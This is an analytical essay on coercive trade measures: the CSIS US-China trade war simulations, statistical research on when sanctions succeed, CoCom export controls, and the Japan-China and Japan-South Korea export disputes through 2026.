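In 2018 and 2019 CSIS combined a theoretical model with simulations involving former officials. In the model, described in *Beyond the Brink* (2019), two countries share the gains from trade, and one proposes a new division. The other can accept it, refuse but keep talking, or refuse and escalate, for instance with tariffs or export controls. Escalation shrinks the total to be shared. The targeted country then faces the same three choices, and this continues until the two agree.

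Escalating can still make sense, because a large share of a smaller total may be worth more than the original share. Suppose that trade is worth 100, split equally, and that each escalation destroys 10. Washington escalates once, hoping to get 60 of the remaining 90 while Beijing settles for 30. If Beijing escalates too, and they agree to equal shares after four steps in total, each gets 30. After five steps only 50 is left, so neither could get more than its original 50 even by taking everything.

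If these are the only two outcomes and p is the chance that Beijing gives in, Washington can expect

60p + 30(1 − p)

which is more than the 50 it already has only if p is above 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 80 percent expects 54 and escalates. If the true chance is one in three, the same decision is worth only 40 on average. A government with a taste for risk might escalate even if it knew the true odds, because it cares more about the possible 60 than about the likely 30.

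In the model, a spiral has two causes: a high appetite for risk and a belief that the rival can't endure much pain. CSIS is inconsistent about whether a spiral needs both. The summary joins them with "and", while the chapters on the model and findings use "or". In the example, either can be enough, and a government with both is especially likely to escalate.

The model also assumes that governments escalate only on purpose and always recognise each other's escalation as deliberate. CSIS justifies this by noting that economic measures usually need official approval. But this assumption excludes the errors that the noisy games examine, which can occur even when officials approve a measure.

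The model also assumes that each government wants the largest gain for itself, whatever the other gets. Like the prisoner's dilemma, it therefore suits coercion better than denial.

### Two simulated trade wars

CSIS tested the model in two one-day simulations in March and May 2019. In each, six American experts played the US government and six others played the Chinese government. The players included a former senator, a former congressman, and people who had worked at the Treasury and the US Trade Representative's office. CSIS staff spoke for all other countries and announced the economic consequences of each move. The teams held two half-hour rounds of formal talks, and the lunch break represented six months.

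The March simulation, set in 2025, concerned intellectual property theft and began with a US ban on imports from 15 Chinese car and car-parts makers. The Chinese team complained to the World Trade Organization, opened trade talks with other countries and let its currency fall by 1.5 percent. Hawks on the team had wanted a fall of 5 to 10 percent, but their colleagues feared scaring off foreign investors. After CSIS staff announced the leak of a Chinese plan to dominate the semiconductor market, the US team tightened export controls on dual-use technology.

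At the first meeting, the Chinese team offered stronger patent protection and easier rules for joint ventures. The US team had prepared for a defiant opponent and responded with a list of complaints, but agreed to pause while China showed progress. The pause ended after lunch, when a report emerged that a former Apple employee had stolen technology for the Chinese company Xiaomi. The US team put 20 Chinese companies on the Entity List and sued Xiaomi. Just before the final meeting, it announced free-trade talks with Taiwan.

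The Chinese team had put up with everything else, but now it restricted study in the United States and opened an investigation into the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn. The team threatened to walk out of the meeting, during which nobody spoke for about a minute. The talks failed, and both teams declared victory.

The May simulation was set in 2021 and concerned China's industrial subsidies. Both teams spent the morning recruiting allies. When Japan restricted Chinese investment in critical technologies and the United States organised a coalition around the idea, the Chinese team encouraged boycotts of Japanese goods. It considered blocking rare-earth exports but decided this was too harsh.

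After lunch the Chinese team said it would report its subsidies to the World Trade Organization, as the rules required. The American team took this as weakness. It blocked imports from 48 Chinese technology companies, opened 30 intellectual-property cases and imposed sanctions on the heads of three manufacturers. The Chinese team held up American farm goods at its ports and put products from 47 US companies under review.

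Before the last meeting, the US team withdrew a threatened 10 percent tariff as a gesture of goodwill, and the Chinese team released the farm goods. This resembles the first step of GRIT, and the meeting that followed was fairly civil. But the tariff had never taken effect, so the US gave up little by withdrawing it. The US sanctions stayed in place, and the day ended without a deal.

The American team took the subsidy offer as a sign that China had a low tolerance for pain and pushed harder, which fits the model well. The March simulation fits less well, because for most of the day only one side escalated. The Chinese team avoided replying in kind and tried to outlast the pressure, which kept the conflict limited but didn't end it.

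### How former officials played

Unlike students in a laboratory, former officials know which measures are legal, which agencies would object and how a negotiating team prepares for a summit. But both days still depended on Americans' ideas of how Chinese leaders think. CSIS acknowledges that no Chinese experts took part and that nobody on the Chinese team represented reform-minded officials.

The players also had little to lose. In March the CSIS staff couldn't keep up with the teams' decisions, and CSIS thinks the lack of consequences made players more reckless. In May a larger staff reported the damage faster, including a 5 percent fall in the Dow Jones share index, but both teams largely ignored it. When their imaginary presidents told them to reach a deal, the negotiators dismissed the request as politically motivated, though real negotiators could lose their jobs for doing so.

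Because the day ended at a known time, the US team could announce talks with Taiwan without facing the consequences. Laboratory experimenters avoid this problem by ending games at random, as Fudenberg and colleagues did.

CSIS found that China preferred informal measures, such as slow inspections, which officials can deny are retaliation. But in April 2025 China introduced formal rare-earth licensing, a milder version of the step that the Chinese team in the simulations had rejected as too harsh. The simulations therefore underestimated how openly China would use its strongest chokepoint, perhaps because they predated its 2020 export control law.

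### Resolve, compromise and decoupling

Export bans on important technology companies frightened the Chinese teams more than broad tariffs did. In March, the additions to the Entity List were the only economic measure that worried them. Even so, they offered concessions only on matters they considered secondary, such as patents and purchases of American goods. They would not negotiate over industrial subsidies on either day.

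CSIS concluded that Washington needs "dual credibility". Beijing has to believe that the United States will bear the costs of a long conflict and that it would accept a compromise and keep to it. The US teams managed the first but hardly attempted the second, making many demands and few offers. Their failure is consistent with CSIS's conclusion but doesn't test it. Testing it would require more simulations in which some US teams combined the same pressure with a specific offer. A Chinese team that regarded subsidies as essential to the Communist Party's rule might still have refused such an offer.

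The most significant finding, according to CSIS, is that escalation past a certain threshold makes some decoupling inevitable, even if neither side wanted it at the start. Harsh measures destroy trust, so each government reduces its dependence on the other in case the conflict resumes. This explanation is plausible, but the simulations are weak evidence for it because the US team's plans included decoupling from the start in both March and May. In March the team planned to cut ties in high technology if China didn't change. In May it assumed that China would never change and set out to limit Chinese companies' access to critical technologies. CSIS also doesn't say where the threshold lies, beyond suggesting that a country may cross it by widening the conflict or violating a "red line".

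Private companies are central to the argument because they may keep moving their supply chains after governments have made peace. Nobody in the simulations played a company, so this part of the finding comes from the actual trade war. By mid-2019, many American firms were moving production from China to countries such as Vietnam and India, or considering it.

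## What statistical studies of sanctions show

The CSIS simulations covered two imaginary disputes, but political scientists have collected data on more than a thousand real cases of sanctions, which they define as limits on trade, aid or finance that a sender threatens or imposes to change a target's policy. Technology restrictions fit that definition when their purpose is coercion, but in most of the recorded cases a large country was pressuring a much smaller one.

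### What counts as success

The best-known dataset comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007). It covers 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000, divided into 204 observations because some cases had several targets or phases. The researchers score each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the sender achieved its goal and on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the two scores and count a product of 9 or more as a success, so both scores must be at least 3. If a sender gets everything it wants by going to war and its sanctions contribute little, the observation scores at most 8 and counts as a failure.

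By this measure, 70 of the 204 observations (34 percent) were successes. The success rate was 51 percent for modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, and 21 to 31 percent for more ambitious ones.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Robert Pape (1997) re-examined an earlier edition, which reported 40 successes in 115 cases, and rejected 35 of the successes. He concluded that force had settled 18, that the target had made no clear concession in 8, that 6 were not sanctions, and that 3 were impossible to judge. That left 5 successes, or about 4 percent of the 115 cases.

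Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that their study assessed whether sanctions had contributed to an outcome, not whether they had caused it. Pape defended his count in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). His figure is more useful to a government that plans to rely on sanctions alone, while Hufbauer's is more useful to one that is adding sanctions to other pressure.

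A third team searched news archives for threats as well as sanctions. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005*, found 1,412 cases. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of them and only threatened them in the other 567. The success rate depends heavily on how one defines success and how one counts the 388 cases that were unfinished or had no known outcome.

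| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gives way, at least in part | 384 | 27% | 37.5% |
| Target gives way or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| Sender achieves more of its goals than the target does | 454 | 32% | 44% |

A newer project, the Global Sanctions Data Base, has similar figures for sanctions that governments actually imposed. The New York Times (2022) reported that senders achieved about half of their stated goals at least partly, and about 35 percent completely.

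Sanctions therefore sometimes work, but "a third of sanctions work" is not a much better forecast than "sanctions never work". Nearly half the cases that Morgan and colleagues collected are purely trade disputes, which Pape would exclude. Their cases from 2000 to 2005 also include 71 in which the United States pressed other countries to exempt Americans from prosecution at the International Criminal Court.

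### The threats that never became sanctions

Suppose a government threatens 100 targets with sanctions. Sixty give way at once. The government imposes sanctions on the other 40, and 8 of those give way later. Its threats have worked 68 percent of the time, but a researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 20 percent, because the targets most afraid of sanctions gave way before any were imposed.

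This selection effect matters because the early datasets contained very few cases in which sanctions were threatened but never imposed. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, counted only five among the 116 cases in the second edition of Hufbauer's study. To find more, he examined American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and the environment, where US law requires officials to announce their threats. In 195 such episodes, the target made significant concessions 66.7 percent of the time when Washington only threatened sanctions and 41.7 percent of the time when it imposed them.

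The gap was widest for labour standards, where 15 of 26 threats succeeded and none of the 7 imposed sanctions did. In trade disputes, the category closest to technology controls, 56 percent of threats and 33 percent of imposed sanctions succeeded. That group included only 15 imposed sanctions, so the difference could be due to chance.

The figures from Morgan and colleagues show a smaller gap. If negotiated settlements count as successes and unknown outcomes as failures, the sender succeeded in 262 of the cases that never went beyond threats (46 percent) and 314 of the cases in which it imposed sanctions (37 percent). The data include many threats that the sender dropped, which lowers the success rate for threats.

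Selection can also work the other way, because governments may choose not to threaten a target they expect to refuse. The threats on record therefore probably had better prospects than a random threat would.

A government that restricts a technology without warning skips the threat stage, when coercion seems to work best. The H20 letter of April 2025, for example, came with no public demand that Beijing could have met to prevent it.

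### Why rivals sanction each other more and gain less

In August 1990 the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq for invading Kuwait. Nearly all of Iraq's trading partners took part, and the sanctions cut its national output by about half, but Iraq did not withdraw until an American-led coalition drove it out. A year later the United States put far milder pressure on Israel, withholding $10 billion in loan guarantees to stop it building settlements in the occupied territories. Israel's prime minister refused and lost the next election, and his successor agreed to freeze new settlements.

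*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) uses these cases to introduce a theory based on how much future conflict governments expect with each other. A government that expects many more conflicts with its rival cares about their relative position as well as its own losses, so it will accept losses from sanctions that hurt the rival more. But the rival also expects these conflicts, so it fears that any concession will weaken it in the next dispute.

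A simplified version of the argument shows how this works. Suppose each government values its own gains plus φ times its gains relative to the other side, where φ is higher when it expects more conflict. Sanctions cost the target t and the sender s. The sender is willing to impose them if

φ(t − s) > s

A concession of size x takes x from the target and gives it to the sender, which changes their relative position by 2x. The most that the target will concede to avoid sanctions is therefore

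x = (t + φ(t − s)) / (1 + 2φ)

The table shows the results when sanctions cost the target 10 and φ is 0.25 between friends and 3 between rivals. The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches Drezner's predictions.

| Cost of sanctions to the sender | Friends | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target concedes up to 8.2 | Target concedes up to 5.3 |
| 6 | Sender won't impose sanctions | Target concedes up to 3.1 |

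Friends rarely threaten each other with sanctions that would be expensive for both. Rivals do, and get little for it.

Hufbauer's data are broadly consistent with this. The table shows the percentage of observations in which sanctions succeeded, grouped by how well the two countries got on beforehand.

| Sender's goal | Cordial | Neutral | Antagonistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 50 | 68 | 13 |
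| Change of regime | 46 | 22 | 15 |
| End to a minor military adventure | 20 | 33 | 0 |
| Weaker military | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Other major policy change | 56 | 29 | 0 |
| All goals | 46 | 33 | 19 |

Sanctions succeeded in only nine of the observations involving antagonists, and in seven of those the sender also used or threatened force. Sanctions between antagonists also did badly when the demand was modest, so the low success rate can't be entirely because enemies make harder demands of each other than friends do. But some of these percentages come from only a handful of cases, and neutral countries conceded to modest demands more often than friendly ones did, which the theory doesn't predict.

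Later research supports the finding that sanctions succeed more often between countries on better terms, but the size of the effect is less certain. Demena and van Bergeijk (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*, pooled 37 studies, 24 of which examined prior relations, and found the same effect. However, *Does research on economic sanctions suffer from publication bias?* (2021) reports a large bias in the published estimates of this effect, probably because researchers and journals prefer results that confirm the theory.

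If Drezner is right, Washington and Beijing should each expect only small concessions from the other, however much harm they can do. The formula includes the term 2φ because a one-sided concession shifts the balance between the two countries. If each gives up something of equal value, the balance stays the same and the fear of future conflict matters much less. Rivals should therefore find it easier to trade suspensions of equal value than to extract one-sided concessions, provided they can agree on what is equal.

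### Strike at once or tighten slowly?

Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to "slam the hammer, don't turn the screw". In their view, gradual sanctions give the target time to find other suppliers and allies and let its leaders rally the public against a foreign threat. The sender's own companies and its competitors also have longer to find ways around the rules. One of their examples is Panama in 1988, where the United States added sanctions in stages, then weakened them with exemptions to protect the Panamanian economy. General Noriega stayed in power until American troops removed him.

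Their figures seem to support this advice. Successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 percent of its national output and failed ones 1.6 percent, leaving out the extreme case of Iraq. Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4 years.

The difference in duration is weak evidence because sanctions usually end when they succeed, while a failed embargo can go on for decades because no leader wants to admit defeat. Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge that cause and effect run in both directions. Duration also doesn't measure how quickly a government escalates. It can impose every sanction on the first day and keep them in place for forty years, or tighten them three times in a month and then settle.

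The same problem affects the newer evidence. Demena and van Bergeijk conclude that sanctions work better when governments impose them quickly, but the 15 studies they pooled on this point measured how long each episode lasted. In *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, Drury (1998) reanalysed Hufbauer's earlier data with a more suitable statistical method and found problems serious enough to affect the policy advice.

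Iraq is a difficult case for the argument that sanctions should be imposed quickly and at full strength. In December 1990 Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott published an article predicting that the sanctions would work, and two of them told Congress that success would probably take one to two years. The coalition went to war within weeks, so their prediction about Kuwait was never tested. But sanctions stayed in place for more than a decade after the war, and Drezner notes that in the first eight years Iraq made concessions only when it also faced military threats.

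A government that imposes restrictions overnight also has no time to persuade other supplier countries to join. Morgan and colleagues found that targets gave way in 51 percent of multilateral cases and 31 percent of unilateral ones. Other countries' participation matters for chipmaking tools, many of which come from the Netherlands and Japan.

### When sanctions work after a threat has failed

*When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?* (Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz, 2005) asks why a target that has refused to give way to a threat of sanctions might give way once they are imposed. It starts from the three reasons a threat can fail. The target may think the sender is bluffing. It may believe the threat but prefer the sanctions to giving way. Or it may expect to face sanctions whatever it does.

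A target may resist a threat of sanctions because it thinks that the sender is bluffing, that it can withstand the sanctions, or that they won't be lifted if it complies. If it is right, either the sender won't impose the sanctions or imposing them won't make the target comply. Imposed sanctions can therefore work only if the target was wrong and later realizes it.

Hovi and colleagues use a dispute between Britain and the Soviet Union as their example of a target that misjudged the sender's determination. The Soviet Union arrested six British citizens on charges of sabotage, espionage and bribery, and Britain threatened to restrict trade if they went on trial. When the trial went ahead in April 1933, Britain banned most Soviet imports, and the Soviet Union retaliated with its own trade ban. In July the Soviet Union released the last two prisoners and both countries lifted their bans. Britain's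 demand was small and specific, and both sides could see how to end the dispute.

The argument assumes that each government acts like a single rational person. It leaves out cases like Israel's, where voters replaced the government that had refused. It is still useful for comparing gradual and sudden pressure. If the rival thinks the sender is bluffing, a modest restriction may be enough to show that it isn't. If the rival has underestimated the damage, a modest restriction may reinforce that mistake, because it does little harm and leaves time to adapt. If the rival expects no relief, a harsher restriction makes matters worse, and the sender would do better to ease a restriction in return for a small concession, to show that compliance brings relief.

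Whether to impose severe restrictions all at once or tighten them gradually depends on what the rival has misjudged. Statistical studies can't settle this choice because their data rarely record what the target believed.

### Ending sanctions

A simple calculation shows how likely relief has to seem before a target will comply. Let y be the cost of complying, s the cost of the sanctions, and r the chance that the sender lifts them after the target has complied. Complying costs the target y + (1 − r)s and refusing costs it s, so it complies only if

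r > y/s

If complying would do the target 10 units of harm and the sanctions do 15, the target will comply only if it thinks relief is at least two-thirds likely. Doubling the harm from sanctions to 30 lowers that threshold to one-third. Harsher sanctions can therefore make up for some distrust, but a target that sees only a 10 percent chance of relief won't comply unless the sanctions do at least ten times as much harm as complying would.

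Sanctions relief seems to have helped in Libya. Hufbauer and colleagues describe the promise to lift sanctions as an important inducement when Libya surrendered two suspects in the bombing of a Pan Am airliner and later gave up its weapons programmes. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and the United States lifted many sanctions in January 2016. But in 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement and restored them, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Any government that negotiates with Washington now has reason to use a lower value of r.

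Domestic politics also keeps sanctions in place. Companies that a restriction protects from foreign competition will lobby to preserve it, and politicians risk looking weak if they lift it. The Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974 denied normal trade terms to communist countries that stopped their citizens from emigrating. Russia was allowing free emigration by the early 1990s, but Congress didn't repeal the amendment for Russia until 2012, in a law that also imposed new sanctions over human rights.

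Syria shows how slow sanctions relief can be even when the target government no longer exists. Bashar al-Assad's regime fell in December 2024. President Trump announced in May 2025 that he would lift American sanctions, and he ended many of them by executive order the next month. Permanently lifting the harshest, those under the Caesar Act, required a vote in Congress, which repealed the act in December 2025. Until then the president could only suspend them for limited periods, which gave investors little confidence.

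Export controls are easier to lift than sanctions written into a statute, because BIS and MOFCOM can change most of them without new legislation. But officials can restore these controls as quickly as they can remove them, so the ease of lifting them doesn't raise r.

Researchers have studied how sanctions end much less than whether they work. A dataset that Hana Attia and Julia Grauvogel published in 2023 should help, since it records whether senders set clear conditions for relief, set fixed expiry dates or eased their sanctions in stages. Some earlier studies, summarised by Kline and Hwang, examined politics in the target country. McGillivray and Stam found that a change of leader strongly affects how long sanctions last only if the country is not a democracy, and Allen found that sanctions on democracies are shorter. China is not a democracy and its leadership changes rarely, so neither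 finding suggests that restrictions on it will end quickly.

### Do great powers answer in kind?

Sanctions datasets record whether a target gave way, but not whether its reply provoked a further response. To follow an exchange over time, researchers use event data. They take news reports of what one government said or did to another and score each event on a scale from very cooperative to very hostile. They then add up each government's scores by week or month and can compare the resulting series with its rival's.

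The main study of great powers is *Three-Way Street* (1990), by Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman. They used three event datasets to follow relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and China over about four decades from the late 1940s. Their statistical model predicted each government's behaviour from its own past behaviour and that of the other two. Including a government's own past behaviour matters because two governments that are hostile year after year may appear to be retaliating when each is only continuing its own policy.

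Goldstein and Freeman found plenty of such inertia, but also reciprocity. The United States, the Soviet Union and China generally answered cooperation and hostility in kind, though the strength of the response varied between pairs of countries and between datasets.

Inertia makes reciprocity hard to notice. Suppose that a government's cooperation each month equals 0.6 times its own level in the previous month plus 0.2 times its rival's. If the rival raises its cooperation by 10 and keeps it there, the government's cooperation rises by only 2 at first. The increase then grows to 3.2, then 3.9, and eventually settles at 5. A rival that gave up after one month would conclude that the government doesn't reciprocate. Goldstein and Freeman therefore favoured sustained conciliatory moves, as Osgood did in GRIT.

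The political scientist Russell Leng reached a compatible result with data on 40 international crises between 1816 and 1980. Governments that matched the other side's moves while remaining open to compromise were the most likely to avoid both war and diplomatic defeat. Bullying more often led to escalation. But in an earlier study of evenly matched states that went through three crises in a row, Leng found that their bargaining tended to become more coercive each time, as the loser of one crisis resolved to be tougher in the next.

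These studies make it reasonable to expect Washington and Beijing to reciprocate restraint as well as restrictions. They provide less evidence on whether reciprocity keeps a rivalry limited, since tit-for-tat can also prolong a dispute. Event data also combine threats, speeches, trade deals and troop movements on one scale. A friendly summit could therefore cancel out a new export control in the monthly total, even if only the control affected chipmakers.

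### From weak targets to equal rivals

In the median case in Hufbauer's data, the sender's economy was about 105 times the size of the target's. The US economy is less than twice the size of China's at market exchange rates. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions were about as likely to succeed when the ratio was 10 or less as when it was higher, but a ratio of 10 is still far above the ratio between the US and China.

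The rivals' equality matters mainly because each can retaliate. Morgan and colleagues give every case a single target, so an American chip control and a Chinese mineral control imposed in reply would appear as two cases. If each side then conceded a little, both cases could count as successes even if both countries ended up worse off than before. The success rates therefore can't show how often sanctions lead to a spiral of retaliation.

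Most of these datasets measure concessions, but restrictions imposed for denial have a different aim. Pape separates sanctions from what he calls a strategic embargo, which withholds critical goods to prevent or delay improvements in a rival's military. By his reasoning, one should judge such an embargo by its effect on the rival's capabilities. A chip control could therefore win no concessions and still do what its designers wanted. The sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s may be an example. Hovi and colleagues cite George Lopez and David Cortright's argument that these sanctions worked because they kept Saddam Hussein from buying what he needed to rebuild his weapons programmes, whether or not he wanted to comply.

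Hufbauer's data include 29 observations in which the sender tried to weaken the target's military, nine of which were successes. Seven of those nine also involved military force or other measures such as covert action, and several come from the two world wars, so they provide little evidence of what export controls can achieve in peacetime.

The arguments about expectations carry over better than the success rates, because they don't depend on one country being much larger than the other.

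## Earlier cases: CoCom and three disputes involving Japan

Individual cases can show what the sanctions datasets leave out, such as how a target responded and whether trade recovered after a restriction ended. Four are useful for comparison: the Western technology controls of the Cold War, the disruption of China's rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan's controls on chipmaking materials for South Korea from 2019 to 2023, and the controls China imposed on Japan in January 2026.

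### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members came to include Japan and most of NATO. Delegates met in Paris to agree on lists of goods with military uses, such as computers, telecoms equipment and machine tools. Because CoCom's purpose was denial, the historian Tor Egil Førland, whose work Kline and Hwang summarise, called it a tool of economic warfare and distinguished it from sanctions.

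The Soviet Union had little to restrict in return. Around 1949, apparently in response to US controls, it cut shipments of manganese and chromium, which American steelmakers needed, but the United States found other suppliers. After that, the Soviet Union responded mainly by evading the controls. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology, according to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Texas National Security Review, 2025). *Hard Then, Harder Now* draws three lessons for today's controls on China: lists of controlled goods grow, the rival gets much of the technology anyway, and the countries imposing the controls quarrel with each other.

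The control lists grew partly because civilian technology also strengthens an army. In 1976 a Pentagon panel led by J. Fred Bucy recommended controlling the knowledge needed to design and make products, instead of the products. The panel wanted shorter lists, but the same knowledge serves both civilian and military production, so the idea widened US controls. Congress added to the pressure for controls by publicising any sale that seemed to have helped the Soviet military. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

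But CoCom members also made large cuts to their lists in 1954 and 1958, under pressure from European governments that wanted to trade. By the 1960s they had settled on a narrow embargo that Lind and Mastanduno agree worked reasonably well. Governments could also ask for an exception if a product had lost its military importance or was unlikely to have a military use. In the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved, there were thousands of exceptions each year. The lists expanded again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Lists therefore seem to grow and shrink with the level of fear, so the first lesson is too strong if it means that they can only grow.

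The evidence for the second lesson is mixed. Using documents from a Soviet source, the Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. This shows how badly the controls leaked, but it also suggests that the technology was worth withholding. That is hard to reconcile with Lind and Mastanduno's argument that the Soviet economy was too dysfunctional to use what it stole well. They partly answer this by noting that the Soviet military was much better at innovation than civilian industry.

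More favourable assessments conclude that CoCom delayed Soviet progress. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years, though he was judging his own programme. A delay of that length matters more in a race that both sides expect to end within five years than in a rivalry that lasts forty years.

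The third lesson has the best support. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar ones. It and a Norwegian company then sold the machines to the Soviet Union, which used them to make quieter submarine propellers. France later said that its own sales were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits. Each breach thus gave other suppliers a reason to sell too.

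The worst quarrel came after Poland declared martial law in 1981. Washington imposed sanctions on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe and extended them to European companies. European governments told their firms to ignore the sanctions, and President Reagan lifted them in November 1982. The allies had accepted CoCom as a way to deny the Soviet Union technology, but they had never agreed to use technology controls to punish its behaviour, and they objected when Washington turned to coercion. There was less conflict in the late 1950s and the 1960s, when Washington mostly deferred to its allies' wish for a short list of controlled goods.

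CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 participating countries, including Russia, and lets each decide what to export. CoCom's history therefore shows how governments can loosen controls during a rivalry, but not how they can negotiate an end to them while it continues.

### China and Japan, 2010

In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard ships near the Senkaku islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan arrested the captain. China demanded his release, suspended high-level contacts and detained four employees of a Japanese company. About two weeks after the collision, traders reported that Chinese customs officers were holding up rare earths bound for Japan. Japan released the captain on 24 September, but China then demanded an apology and compensation,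 which Japan refused. The stoppage lasted nearly two months, according to Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012).

Japan met the first demand and then faced a second, the sequence that Schelling thought would make a target reluctant to comply. Nobody can say how much the rare earths contributed to the captain's release, since Japan was under several kinds of pressure at once.

China's leaders may not even have ordered an embargo. Beijing denied it, and no published order has been found. Japanese importers reported widespread disruption soon after the arrest, which is hard to explain as a coincidence. But in July, two months before the collision, China had cut its 2010 export quota for all countries by about 40 percent, so some exporters were already running short of permits. In 2013, Amy King and Shiro Armstrong examined Japanese customs data port by port and found no uniform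 fall in imports after the collision. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston also found the trade figures inconclusive. An informal slowdown that officials enforced unevenly fits this evidence better than a complete ban.

Japan had no comparable material to withhold and didn't retaliate in kind. In March 2012 it joined the United States and the European Union in a complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about China's export quotas and duties on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. China argued that these measures conserved resources and protected the environment. It lost the case in March 2014 and its appeal that August, and removed the quotas and duties in 2015. The complaint didn't cover the alleged embargo, which had ended long before and would have been hard to prove. The case gave China a respectable way to drop a published policy, but the process took three years and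 didn't settle the dispute over the islands.

Japan also paid for alternatives to Chinese supply. It put $250 million into the Australian producer Lynas in 2011, and supported recycling and research into magnets that need fewer rare earths. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from around 90 percent to around 60 percent within a decade. Most private investors did worse, because prices collapsed after 2011. The American producer Molycorp filed for bankruptcy in 2015, while Lynas survived with help from its Japanese lenders.

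In September 2012 the Japanese government bought three of the islands from their private owner, which led to large protests in China. This time China did not halt rare earth exports. The WTO case was under way and Japanese companies had cut their consumption, so a second halt would probably have achieved less and driven away more customers.

Japan only partly diversified its rare-earth supply. According to CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan*, China still supplied 63 percent of Japan's imported rare-earth metals in 2024. Another 32 percent came from Vietnam, whose industry is closely tied to China's.

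### Japan and South Korea, 2019 to 2023

In the next case, Japan imposed the restrictions. In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans it had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan maintained that a 1965 treaty had settled all these claims. From 4 July 2019 it required a separate licence for each export to South Korea of three materials: hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches chips; photoresist, a light-sensitive coating used to print circuits; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for displays. In August it removed South Korea from the list of countries eligible for simplified licensing.

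Japan said that South Korea's export controls were lax and denied that it was retaliating for the court ruling. That left South Korea without a clear condition to meet. South Korea strengthened its export control office and law, and announced in May 2020 that it had dealt with every concern Japan had raised, but Japan kept its own controls in place.

South Korea responded by taking Japan off its own list of trusted trading partners and complaining to the WTO. South Korean consumers boycotted Japanese beer, clothing and holidays. In August 2019 Seoul also said it would leave an agreement under which the two countries shared military intelligence about North Korea. This alarmed the United States, an ally of both, which pressed them to settle. Hours before the agreement was due to expire in November, Seoul suspended its withdrawal and its WTO complaint, and Japan agreed to talks on export controls.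 Japan eased the rules for some photoresist shipments the next month, but the talks went no further and Seoul revived its complaint in June 2020.

The direct damage was small. Japan went on issuing licences, and Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's main chipmakers, didn't have to stop production. But the South Korean government had begun to spend heavily on local materials, and chipmakers became more willing to test Korean suppliers. Imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by almost nine-tenths between 2018 and 2022. Photoresist was much harder to replace, and Japan still supplied roughly three-quarters of South Korea's photoresist imports in 2022.

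The controls ended after a change of government in South Korea. On 6 March 2023 President Yoon's government announced that a Korean foundation would compensate the workers instead of the Japanese companies. Ten days later Japan said it would lift the controls on the three materials, and South Korea agreed to withdraw its WTO complaint. South Korea restored Japan's trusted status in April, and Japan restored South Korea's in July. This sequence resembles Osgood's GRIT, except that South Korea's opening concession was large and unpopular at home. Both countries also wanted to cooperate against North Korea, which gave them a reason to settle that the United States and China lack.

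### China and Japan, 2026

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that Japan could use its armed forces if a Chinese attack on Taiwan threatened Japan's survival. Beijing demanded that she retract the remark, and she refused. On 6 January 2026 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users, and to anyone else whose use of them could strengthen Japan's military. It also threatened legal action against people in other countries who passed such goods on to Japan.

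China then tightened the controls in steps. On 24 February it listed 40 Japanese organisations, as Jiang and Xiong (2026) explain in *MOFCOM Announces Tiered Listing of 40 Japanese Entities*. It barred half of them from receiving dual-use goods and put the other half on a watchlist that brought stricter checks. In late June China barred another 20, including a defence research institute and subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Electric, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*.

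CSIS reports that in the first two months of the restrictions, Chinese exports of controlled products to Japan fell 43 percent and rare-earth shipments fell 78 percent. China hasn't imposed a complete ban. By June, light rare earths were moving almost normally, but China had sent Japan no dysprosium or terbium all year, both of which are used in high-performance magnets. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) reports that the restrictions appear designed to hurt Japan without provoking the United States.

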